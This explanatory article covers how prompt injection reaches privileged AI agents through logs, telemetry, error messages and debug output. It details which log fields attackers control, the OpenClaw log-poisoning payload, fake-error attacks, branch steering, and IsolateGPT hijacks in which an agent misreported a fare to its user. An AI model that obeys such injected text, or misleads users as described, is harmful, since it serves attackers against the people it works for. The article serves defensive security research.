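# How untrusted content reaches privileged AI components through logs, debug output and monitoring dashboards

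## What keeps untrusted text away from a privileged model, and where do logs come in?

Many AI assistants use a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, sending a message, changing a database or restarting a server. They also read text from strangers, such as incoming email, web pages and bug reports. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it does the most harm when the model that reads the stranger's text can also use tools. Some designers therefore divide the work between a quarantined model, which reads the outside text and has no tools, and a privileged model, which can use tools or take other consequential actions. The design keeps raw outside text away from the privileged model.

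This division works only if outside text has no route to the privileged model, and designers easily overlook one such route. Ordinary software copies fragments of what outsiders send it into logs, error messages and monitoring dashboards. The outside text then reaches the privileged model when the model reads those records to find a fault, or when an operator (a person who runs or debugs the system) pastes them into the model's prompt.

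### Prompt injection

An application usually builds the prompt for its language model by joining strings. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p||d), where p is the developer's instruction, d is the data, || means "followed by", and F is the model that processes the joined text. In its example, p is an instruction for a software agent to inspect a bug report and fix the issues in it. The person who files the report writes d and can include their own instructions in it.

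The attacker does not need access to the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside data that the model reads. All attacks through logs are of this kind.

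Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database code into a web form, the site pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing the structure of the query first, so that the database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and the buffer overflow, because in each case one channel carries both commands and data. But the same fix doesn't work for prompt injection, because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from values, and natural language has no grammar of that sort. David C therefore thinks the comparison is dangerous, since it suggests that an equally clean fix exists. A language model only predicts the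 next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and "data" and "instruction" are not categories in that process.

Developers use delimiters, role labels and warnings to mark what kind of text each part of a prompt contains. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these practices are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role tags, such as user and tool output, and trained small classifiers to recognise the role from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style contradicted its tag, in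 models including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the results mostly matched the role that the text sounded like. A command in a tool's output can therefore gain the user's authority if it sounds like the user.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) state the argument mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), and it uses the same conversion for the developer's instructions and untrusted data, so the word "the" starts out as the same vector in both. If an observer must guess from one vector whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap, so any overlap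 leaves some error.

The last two steps of the proof are that untrusted text enters the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one message. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its encoding. They assume, rather than prove, the overlap in deeper layers, where context has already changed the vectors, and the theorem does not predict how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to systems that enforce the separation outside the model, for instance with a program that decides which tool calls to allow.

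The success rate of attacks varies a good deal with the setting and the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where 4.7% of attacks succeeded at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that the success rate by the 200th attempt reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them in a system that worked through a graphical interface. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Models are therefore improving on at least some tests, but more training does not reliably make them more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research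 in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. The figures for repeated attempts matter most for logs, because a person who can send a website one request can usually send it thousands.

### The two-model design

If a model cannot reliably refuse injected instructions, the system around it can limit what those instructions reach. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed a design with three components. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use the tools. The quarantined model handles anything an outsider might have written, and Willison expects that it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between the models and carries out their actions.

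In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which responds with a command to fetch one email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller does this without showing the email's text to the privileged model. Next, the privileged model issues a command to run the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: `$VAR1`". The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the actual email, sends the prompt to the quarantined model, and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. It sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then issues a command to show the user a line of text containing `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary.

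Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting email. The privileged model could delete the mailbox, but it doesn't receive the instruction because it is given only two variable names. The summary is as dangerous as the email because it is also tainted, meaning that it contains or derives from text that an outsider could have chosen. An injection can make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output, so Willison forbids passing that output to the privileged model.

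He allows one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might still get a complaint classified as an invoice, but a category name from a fixed list can't contain a new instruction.

Short free text is harder to judge. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses six designs collected by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, including one of his own. In one of the collection's case studies, a quarantined model can pass on descriptions of a programming interface, with method names limited to 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe because a name of about that length can suggest a destructive command.

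Companies that use the split are also tempted to let a little text through. In *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, Querna describes the system at C1, whose agents approve or deny employees' requests for access to software. A quarantined agent usually turns the employee's stated reason into one of several fixed choices. When the privileged agent needs a summary, it gets a shortened, cleaned-up version of the original wording. Under Willison's stricter rule, that summary is still tainted, however carefully it was cleaned.

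Even a faultless version of the design leaves some attacks open. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models it in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. In this formalization, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong. A wrong answer can still leak private data. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan is to read the user's private notes and an attacker's email, have the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and send the reply. The hijacked model copies the notes into the draft, and the system sends them to the attacker in a call the plan already included. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly notes that poisoned data can corrupt tool arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

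The protection against added tool calls works only if the privileged model never sees untrusted content. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" and worried most about its complexity. He warned that all the protection becomes "wasted effort" if developers cannot add features without making a mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. Logging is a feature of nearly every system, but hardly anyone thinks of it as an input to a model.

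### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting such data, distinguishes three forms. A log is a series of timestamped messages, such as a note that a server received a request for a certain page. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as the error rate or the load on a processor. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each of which records a single operation and its details, called attributes.

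The application's own code writes these records, which makes them look like the system's own words, but some of their content comes from elsewhere. OpenTelemetry's sample attributes include the query at the end of a web address and the user agent, a string that identifies the browser. Whoever sends the request chooses both. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) observes that attackers deliberately write many of the fields in security logs. Metrics give them less room, because an outsider can push up an error count but cannot fit a sentence into a number. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) nevertheless count metrics and traces, along with logs, as telemetry that an attacker can manipulate. In the attack they outline, a burst of failed requests sets off an alert, which makes an AI agent start reading the telemetry.

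For a long time, developers and operators read the telemetry themselves. Monitoring software collected it, stored it for searching, and raised alerts when something looked wrong, and a person then worked out the cause. Now that work may be done by an operations agent, an AI agent that reads telemetry to diagnose faults and proposes or carries out repairs. *LogJack* (2026) describes such agents reading cloud logs, configuration stores and the output of automated software builds, often with tools that let them run commands on the infrastructure. An agent with these powers is a privileged model, even if its designers don't call it one.

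Older security practice did treat logs as a target, but with human readers in mind. In log injection, an attacker forges or cuts off entries, often to hide traces of a break-in, and the standard defences protect the format of the record. Pasquini and colleagues point out that these defences do nothing against text aimed at an AI agent, because the attacker needs only a correctly formed entry that contains a plausible but false explanation of an error. An engineer might wonder why a browser's name includes advice on repairing the database, but a language model has the weaknesses described above and may take the advice.

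Telemetry also counts as internal data. A team that builds the two-model design looks for trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. It will quickly find the mailbox and the web browser, but it may overlook the log store, which sits inside the company's network and holds files written by the company's own servers. Once a fragment of an email becomes part of a log line, the line may not show that a stranger wrote the fragment. Pasquini and colleagues write that research on operations agents also assumed, until recently, that telemetry was "faithful and trustworthy". By November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, were citing manipulated telemetry as an example of how each data source an agent reads gives attackers another way in.

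Add-ons for AI agents show how easily this assumption fails. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined "skills", packages that give an agent extra abilities, and found 437 that exposed passwords or keys. In 352 of them the cause was information exposure, mostly through debug logging. A printed line just scrolls past on a developer's own machine, but the software that runs an agent captures it and puts it in the model's context, the text the model works from. These findings concern secrets that reach a model by accident, but an attacker's text can take the same route.

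Good security practice makes the problem worse. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and Querna reports that C1 logs every agent action, including prompt content. Investigators need such records, but in a two-model system a complete log contains all the text that the variable names were meant to hide. In Willison's email example, a developer could add a debugging line to the controller that logs each prompt after `$VAR1` is filled in. If someone later asks the privileged model why a summary failed, and the model opens the log, it will read the email even though the two-model exchange itself hasn't changed.

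### Two meanings of "side channel"

A route like this is a side channel in one sense of the term: a path the designers did not intend as an input, by which outside text or signals reach a component. Security engineers more often use the term for a path by which secrets leak out, which doesn't require any text to come in. According to the *side channel* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, an attacker uses such a channel to infer a secret from a program's running time, memory use or power consumption. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack* entry, written with spacecraft in mind, however, also covers attackers who disturb the hardware, for example with a voltage glitch, to make a program skip a check.

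A log can leak information to an attacker or carry the attacker's text into the system, and the two are easy to confuse. Dongol gives an example of a leak. An agent reads a private setting, and only one value of that setting lets it use a certain internal tool. The attacker sends an email that makes the model try the tool. If the attacker can see refusals, in an error message or a security log, whether one appears reveals the setting. A team can close this leak by controlling who sees the refusals and how much detail they contain. Those controls don't help when the attacker is using the log to get text in, because the attacker can write to the log without ever seeing it.

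## How does an outsider's text get into a log that a model reads?

An outsider's text reaches a model through a log in five stages. Someone sends a request, the software copies part of it into a record, a log store keeps the record, something triggers a model to read the logs, and the record enters the model's context. The attack fails if anything stops the text at any stage. Ordinary features of logging systems stop or garble a good deal of text, even where nobody meant them as a defence.

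Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the whole route on SocialNet, a social network used for testing. The attacker asks to follow another member but sends a sentence of about 130 characters in place of the member's name. The first half of the sentence gives a false but plausible cause for errors on the site, and the second half recommends a repair that would install software from a source the attacker controls.

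### From the request to the model's context

First, the request has to reach the software with the sentence intact. Servers limit the size of requests and refuse some characters. Web addresses cannot contain spaces, so a sentence placed in an address arrives with %20 between its words and similar codes for many symbols. In HotelReservation, another of the test applications, outsiders could taint only traces, and the only text of theirs that those traces recorded was web addresses. Pasquini and colleagues found that the encoding sometimes garbled the text so badly that the agent ignored it, though most attacks on that application still worked. The SocialNet sentence avoids this problem because it is sent as a form value, not in the address.

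In the second stage, the server records the text. No SocialNet user has that sentence as a name, so the request fails, and the server logs an error line that includes the whole sentence and states that this user is not registered. A server's configuration determines what it records. One common format in the manual for Apache, a widely used web server, includes the first line of each request, which contains the web address. A longer format adds the user agent and the Referer, a header that is supposed to give the page the visitor came from.

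Some systems deliberately leave certain text out of their logs. When a sign-in fails because the username is wrong, AWS, Amazon's cloud service, records a fixed label instead of what the person typed, so an outsider can't use that field to put a sentence in the log.

In the third stage, a log store keeps all or part of the record. It may cut off long values, rearrange fields or delete old files. *Gateway logging*, the documentation page for the AI assistant OpenClaw, describes typical settings: it starts a new log file each day, rotates a file at 100 MB, and keeps up to five numbered archives. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which tested injections in artificial logs, cautions that truncation and reformatting in real logs could help or hurt an attack.

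Busy systems also keep only a sample of their traces. Some select traces when a request arrives, before anyone knows whether it will fail. Others use what OpenTelemetry calls tail sampling, which waits until most or all of a trace is complete and can then keep every trace that contains an error while dropping some of the successful ones.

Once the text is in the log, something has to trigger a model to read it. Pasquini and colleagues found three triggers for operations agents: an automatic alert, a ticket or chat message from a person, and a fixed schedule. Their test systems raised an alert after more than 100 failed web requests within 60 seconds, which an attacker can easily produce. An attacker who can file tickets has even more control, because they choose when to report a fault and how to describe it. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker can only leave the text in place and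 wait, and the log store may delete it before the agent reads it.

Even an active agent reads only what it retrieves. In the SocialNet run, the agent spent its first four steps on metrics. At the fifth step it opened the web server's log, and the attacker's sentence entered its context along with the genuine errors. The agent would have missed the sentence if it had stopped at the metrics or opened a different service's log. Attacks on a third application, an online shop, succeeded slightly less often than on SocialNet. The researchers attribute this mainly to the shop having more telemetry that outsiders could not taint, which made the agent less likely to open a tainted record. An attacker can make the agent more likely to read the sentence by putting it into many requests and several fields.

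### Fields that outsiders control

Many log fields are copies of whatever the client sent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* lists web addresses, user agents, request bodies, domain names, email headers and attempted usernames. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes an AI system for investigating intrusions, adds object keys, the names of files in cloud storage. Whoever writes or requests a file chooses its key, and the provider's log records it word for word. By contrast, software writes the timestamp and the error code, and an outsider can influence an IP address only within limits.

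| Field | How an outsider sets it | What may stop or distort the text |
|---|---|---|
| User agent, Referer and Origin headers | Sends any text in place of the usual value | Limits on header size |
| Web address and query | Requests a page, which need not exist | Codes in place of spaces and symbols |
| Attempted username | Types a sentence into a login form | Length checks, or a fixed label in the log |
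| Form value or request body | Submits a value that the software cannot use | Many systems record it only after an error |
| Domain name | Causes a lookup of an invented name | Short names without spaces |
| Object key | Writes or requests a file with that name | The storage service's rules for names |

A sentence fits most easily into a header or a form value, where spaces survive. In a domain name or web address, the attacker has to join the words with hyphens or underscores, or accept the codes that replace spaces. A language model can often still read the result, so these limits make an attack less reliable but don't rule it out. The fields that carry outside text into the log also differ between applications, and a team can identify its own only by testing, for instance by sending in a unique, harmless string, called a canary, and then searching the logs for it.

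Security teams sometimes set up decoys, such as a storage area with no real use, because anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* points out that these decoys increase exposure to untrusted text. If a decoy lets visitors write to it, an attacker can put any text there and expect a defender to read it. If the defender uses a language model to investigate, the attacker's text reaches the model.

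### Why failed requests carry text most reliably

Software often has no reason to keep the details of a request that succeeds. When a request fails, a developer needs to know which input caused the failure, so well-designed software records it. *LogJack* notes that in Amazon's log service, an error message usually contains the user input that triggered it. A user with no special access can therefore write to the log by deliberately sending input that causes an error.

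Failures are also easy to cause. Anyone can request a page that doesn't exist or try to log in under an invented name. In SocialNet, one request for a missing page produced a log line that contained the requested path twice and the Referer header once. The sender chose both the path and the header. An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which fields a system logs. Pasquini and colleagues used a tool that provokes errors automatically, and its 120 requests to SocialNet left 29 tainted records.

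Text in a failed request is also more likely to be kept and read by a model than text in a successful one. Apache lets an administrator record the user agent only when a request ends in certain errors, which saves space but keeps the field in cases an attacker can cause. Tail sampling can favour traces with errors. A burst of errors sets off the alert that starts the agent, and the agent then searches for errors because its task is to explain them.

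Stricter input checks don't necessarily keep an outsider's text out of the log. A login form may reject a username because it is far too long and contains spaces, but the software may then write the rejected name to the log.

### Classic log injection

Log injection is much older than AI agents. MITRE's *CWE-117*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that write outside input to a log without neutralising its special characters. The line break matters most, because many logs treat each line as a separate event.

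MITRE illustrates this with a program that expects a number and logs any input it can't read as one. If a visitor sends the word "twenty-one", the program adds one harmless line to the log. An attacker can follow the same word with encoded line breaks and a made-up entry about another user logging out, which then looks like a second, genuine event in the log. Forged entries can hide a break-in or incriminate someone else. Attackers can also send characters that break the log's format, so that automatic tools can't process the file, or exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

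The standard remedy is to escape special characters, which means replacing them with harmless visible codes. Apache has done this for request lines and headers since version 2.0.46, but *CVE-2024-47252* (Covener, 2025) reports that some configurations up to version 2.4.63 did not escape values from Apache's encryption module. One of these values was the server name, which a client sends while setting up an encrypted connection, so an outsider could use it to put escape characters into the log.

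Escaping preserves the boundaries between log records, but it doesn't remove the attacker's words. In an example from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an attacker's username contains a line break and a forged warning about the administrator's account. The unsafe program logs this username as two lines. The corrected program rejects it, because it accepts only names of up to 64 letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores. It then logs the rejected name with the line break turned into a visible `\n`. The resulting single line correctly reports a rejected login, but still contains every word the attacker wrote.

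The repair is good enough for a human auditor, who can see that the odd text is part of a username. Apache's rules would leave the SocialNet sentence unchanged, because it contains only letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. It doesn't forge an entry or break the log's format. A structured format such as JSON would correctly label it as a username. A parser would then treat it only as a username, but a language model may still act on it.

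### The OpenClaw vulnerability

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read its user's messages, connect to cloud services and run commands on a computer. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company found while setting up the assistant. Its staff had configuration problems and asked OpenClaw for help, so OpenClaw read its own logs. When the staff opened the same logs, they found thousands of warnings, some of which contained user-agent strings sent by outside clients.

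OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections over WebSockets, which keep a line open between a client and a server. The source code showed that if a client disconnected before the opening exchange was complete, the gateway logged a warning that included the user agent and the Origin header, which normally names the website that started the connection. The gateway didn't clean or shorten these values. The client didn't have to log in, because the warning was for connections that failed before login. Eye Security sent almost 14,800 characters this way, enough for several pages of instructions. It also cites data from the search engine Shodan showing more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet.

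The text would sit in the log until a user asked OpenClaw to investigate a problem and the assistant opened the file. OpenClaw counts as a privileged model because it may have access to email and a command line, and here it read strangers' text as part of its own diagnostic records.

Eye Security tested whether OpenClaw would obey instructions placed in the header. The server rejected requests with a real line break in the header, so the researchers wrote line breaks as visible characters. The payload imitated the end of the current record and the end of the file, continued with about 13,000 bytes of instructions in the form of an OpenClaw skill, and finished with the start of a fake new record. This was meant to make the model treat the instructions as separate from the header. OpenClaw read the payload, warned its user about a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. The researchers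 could not reliably get it to follow the instructions.

The test showed that a stranger's text could pass through all five stages and enter the context of an agent with powerful tools. The agent recognised this payload, but that is much weaker evidence about how it would handle others. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injection texts on an agent that ran on GPT-4o. None succeeded, and the agent identified about half as malicious, but it usually accepted a short, plausible explanation of an error. Eye Security's payload, with its fake file endings and pages of instructions, was more like the texts that failed. The company expects that a determined attacker could write something more convincing.

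Whether an attack works also depends on the model behind the agent, and Eye Security does not name the one it used. *LogJack* planted commands in logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Noticing an injection does not guarantee that a model will act safely, however. Sonnet noticed the injection in 115 of 160 trials, but it ran other commands that the researchers classed as dangerous in 31 of the 160.

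GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) lists the flaw's official severity as low, at 3.1 out of 10, and files it under CWE-117, the category for classic log injection. The score is higher because an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account. It is lower because the attack is rated as complex, needs a user's participation and can do only limited damage to the integrity of data, with no loss of confidentiality. Eye Security, by contrast, says data could be disclosed if the text leads the agent to reveal what is in its context. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) notes that the impact is limited for people who don't feed their logs to a language model or other automation. The low rating is reasonable for them, but not for someone whose assistant reads the log and can also run commands.

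The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, before the public announcement on 17 February. The code change, OpenClaw's *Gateway* update, replaces control characters and invisible formatting characters with spaces and cuts each value to 300 characters. It covers the two headers and three other values that the client can influence. The length limit is the main defense against Eye Security's payload, because the filter would not remove the visible characters that imitated line breaks. The SocialNet sentence would fit twice into a single 300-character value.

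Eye Security had also recommended that AI agents not read raw logs with untrusted content at all. The update changes only what the gateway writes. In the advisory, GitHub tells users to treat logs as untrusted input during AI-assisted debugging and not to automatically carry out instructions found in them.

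## Can error messages and debug output carry instructions to a privileged model?

OpenClaw read the stranger's text only after a user asked it to investigate a problem. Error messages inside an AI system often reach the model without a user's request, because the controller passes them on as soon as a step fails so that the model can try something else. If an error message quotes the input that caused the failure, it can carry an attacker's text to the model.

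### How a failed check delivers the text it rejected

Suppose an assistant built on the two-model design has to pay an invoice that came by email. The privileged model needs the total, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model, requests the total, and accepts only a number. But hidden text in the email makes the quarantined model return a sentence about a failed payment and a new bank account.

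The controller tries to convert this answer into a number with Python's `float` function. The conversion fails, and Python raises an exception whose message is "could not convert string to float:" followed by the whole sentence. The controller catches the exception and sends the privileged model a retry prompt with a notice that the step failed, the exception's message, and a request for a corrected plan. The check rejected the attacker's sentence, but the error message preserved it, much as a log can preserve a rejected username, so the privileged model now reads it in a prompt from its own controller.

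Tool errors can also carry instructions to the privileged model, even when the quarantined model hasn't been hijacked. A file tool that can't find a file usually quotes the file's name, which a stranger may have chosen, and a web tool may return the text of a site's error page. Debug modes can pass on much more, because some print the full prompt of every model call, including the email. That printout can enter the privileged model's context, as the leaky skills' debug output did.

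Designers can make malformed answers rarer. In *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that work across many requests, the programming interface forces the quarantined model's reply into a fixed schema. The model's instructions forbid commentary and tell it to report failure through a value in the schema, if the schema has one. These measures don't help with tool errors, and a schema field that accepts any string can still contain text written by an attacker.

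### Why models act on error messages

Developers want models to respond to errors, so some make error text more prominent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that often apologised after a failed tool call instead of trying again. Its developers added software that sorts each error into one of six categories, fills in a recovery template with details such as the file path and error message, and inserts the result as a system message just before the model's next turn. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes restating the error as a note in the user's turn instead. Both methods move the error, along with any outside text it quotes, from the tool's output into a role that normally has more authority.

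*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested fake errors on ten models using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. In its "False Error" attack, a malicious tool returns an error and an instruction that the agent supposedly has to follow to get its result. The attack succeeded 39.21% of the time on average, with rates of 1.31% for GPT-5, 65.90% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 85.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructions placed in a tool's description succeeded only 20.21% of the time on average, although GPT-5 was far more vulnerable to those (48.85%) than to false errors. All ten models are now old. The attacker also wrote the tool's entire response, whereas in the invoice example the attacker's sentence is inside a message generated by Python and the controller.

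Error text still strongly affects how newer models behave. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a task up to a tool call, made the call fail, and varied only the text of the error. When a login had expired and the message gave just the cause, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials. When one added sentence told the reader to run a terminal command, which the agent could not do, it recovered in only 6%, even though it had a login tool. When the added sentence named the wrong tool instead, the five models recovered in 81% of trials on average, about the same as their average with the cause alone. The experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't show whether these models would carry out a harmful instruction.

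*Trident* (2026), which proposes a defence that divides an agent among three models, tested four styles of injection. One was a forged access error that suggested the attacker's intended action as the fix. Across all four styles, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 68.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 12.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers avoided the latest models because developers train those to resist this type of injection.

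### How much a fixed error code can carry

The controller could instead report each step with one of K fixed codes, such as "success", "timed out" or "wrong type". After n steps there are Kⁿ possible sequences of codes, so an attacker who controls which code is reported at every step can convey at most log₂(Kⁿ) = n × log₂(K) bits. With 8 codes and 5 steps, the limit is 5 × 3 = 15 bits, or 32,768 sequences.

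A character chosen freely from 26 letters and a space takes log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits, so 15 bits can hold about three characters. At that rate, the 130-character sentence from the SocialNet attack would take 618 bits. English is predictable enough that the sentence could be compressed well below 618 bits, but not to 15.

Besides having limited capacity, error codes have fixed wording. As with Willison's fixed categories, an attacker can influence only which code appears. Even a very long run of codes gives the model only "timed out" and "wrong type" to read, unless some part of the system decodes the run into a sentence. Free text has no such restriction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this difference into its rules by ranking types of output by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted data to 1 bit, a choice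 from a fixed list has a somewhat higher limit, and a string has no limit. A policy can therefore let an important action depend on a yes-or-no answer but not on a string.

*Trident* counts the bits that untrusted content can pass to the planning model while the agent runs. The planning model chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text. Instead, it sends questions to a quarantined model, and each answer chosen from k categories uses log₂(k) bits of an influence budget, β. If the outcome of a query or tool call could depend on hidden data, the planner receives only OK or FAIL, which uses 1 bit of a feedback budget, σ. The controlling software also counts bits for less obvious signals, such as the length of a list. It rejects questions that request verbatim text as a fixed-choice answer, because a planner could otherwise extract a sentence one letter at a time.

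*Trident* proves, and checks in Lean, that an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions for a given task when the models' random choices and the user's decisions are held fixed. If the budgets β and σ are both zero, the attacker can't change the sequence.

In the tests, injections were typically 428 characters long, and a median of 376 to 400 of those characters reached undefended models. No piece longer than 46 characters reached a *Trident* planner, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in attack-free runs or in the planner's own proposals. This is good evidence that the design keeps the attacker's wording out. The bit limit is much weaker protection. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for outcomes, depending on the model, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million different runs. The researchers set the budgets too high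 to stop anything in the main tests, so they credit the results to hiding the text from the planner, the policies on tool calls and the user's review.

A single bit can do damage if one of the available choices is harmful. Suppose a plan sends a payment to a second account whenever the first transfer fails. An attacker who controls the second account only has to make the first transfer fail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker supplies false information, such as a fake button on the screen, and the agent takes a dangerous path that its plan already allows. The risk is considerable for agents that operate a graphical interface, because about half the steps in their plans are fallbacks that go unused in a given run.

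Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested 74 such attacks on CaMeL-NOVA, a two-model system for graphical interfaces that fixes its plan in advance. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time without injecting explicit instructions. The researchers then built a system that limits in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use. This reduced the success rate to 0%, and the agent could still do 97% of its normal work. A team that switches to fixed error codes therefore also has to check what each code can trigger.

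### The attacks on IsolateGPT

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated what can happen when a model that directs other software reads text from an outside app. They attacked IsolateGPT, a system that runs each third-party app in a separate compartment with its own language model. After each app finishes, its raw output enters the context of a central model, the execution manager, which decides what to do next, including which app to run. In the tests, a user requests the fare between two streets from two taxi apps, the honest MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide.

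In the first attack, Execution Flow Disruption, QuickRide ran first and returned a warning that criminals were using all fare-calculating tools. The manager stopped without running MetroHail and told the user that the tools had a technical error. In the second, Execution Manager Hijack, MetroHail ran first and returned its fare. QuickRide then returned an instruction to report a normal fare for QuickRide and an inflated one for MetroHail. QuickRide's own model repeated this instruction word for word to the manager, which followed it. In one example, MetroHail's fare was $54, but the manager told the user it was $85.

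In both attacks, the text arrived in ordinary app output, not in an exception or retry prompt. The attacks are still relevant to error messages, because an error that quotes an app's output would put the same words in the same place. Li and colleagues ran the attacks on IsolateGPT's public code and describe a successful example of each, which shows that the path exists, but they don't report how often the attacks succeed.

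Li and colleagues' own design, ACE, removes this path by planning before any model reads untrusted data. A planning model that receives only the user's request writes a short program. The program calls placeholder apps, such as "fare calculator", because the planner has no list of the user's installed apps. Another model then matches each placeholder to an installed app, judging each pair separately so that one app's description can't rule out a competing app. Ordinary software runs the program and checks that each app returns the expected type of data. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they write that an app's output never enters a model's prompt.

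When the researchers repeated the hijack against ACE, the user received MetroHail's real fare and the word "TypeError" instead of QuickRide's fare. QuickRide had returned a sentence where the program expected a price, and the error message contained the type of error but not the sentence. ACE also handles timeouts without a model, using software that stops the app and reports the failure to the running program. In 1,054 test cases from a standard injection benchmark, the injected text never caused an attacker's app to run. QuickRide could still return a false fare, since a false price is the right type of data.

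The drawback is that no model can change the plan in response to what happens during execution, so if an app fails in an unexpected way, no model reads the error and works out another approach. The program can branch only on conditions the planner specified beforehand. Its loops can count through whole numbers or repeat while a single variable stays true, but they can't stop early. ACE still achieved overall accuracy between 80% and 95% on a set of tool-use tasks using GPT-4.1.

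However, those tasks suit a fixed plan. *Trident* uses 45 tasks, and in 43 of them untrusted content determines part of the plan, such as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a caterer's email requests. *Trident* did not test ACE, but it did test CaMeL, which also writes its program before reading any data. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 9.8% of the tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. *Trident*'s own system, which can replan from its limited answers, completed 54.2%. Of the attacks on it, 4.1% succeeded if the user approved every request, and none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

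### Two versions of each error

A system that lets its privileged model replan has to tell the model when something fails. It can do this safely by producing two versions of each error, a full one for operators and one with fixed wording for the model. entelix, a code library for building AI agents, works this way. Its code comments include a rule against repeating input in the model's version, because the input may contain a prompt injection.

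| Problem | What operators can see | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's service fails | The status code and the provider's message | "upstream model error" |
| A login fails | The provider's explanation | "authentication failed" |
| The software can't encode an output | The underlying error, with internal type names | "output could not be serialised" |
| A request is invalid | The full error | "invalid input:" and the message that came with the error |

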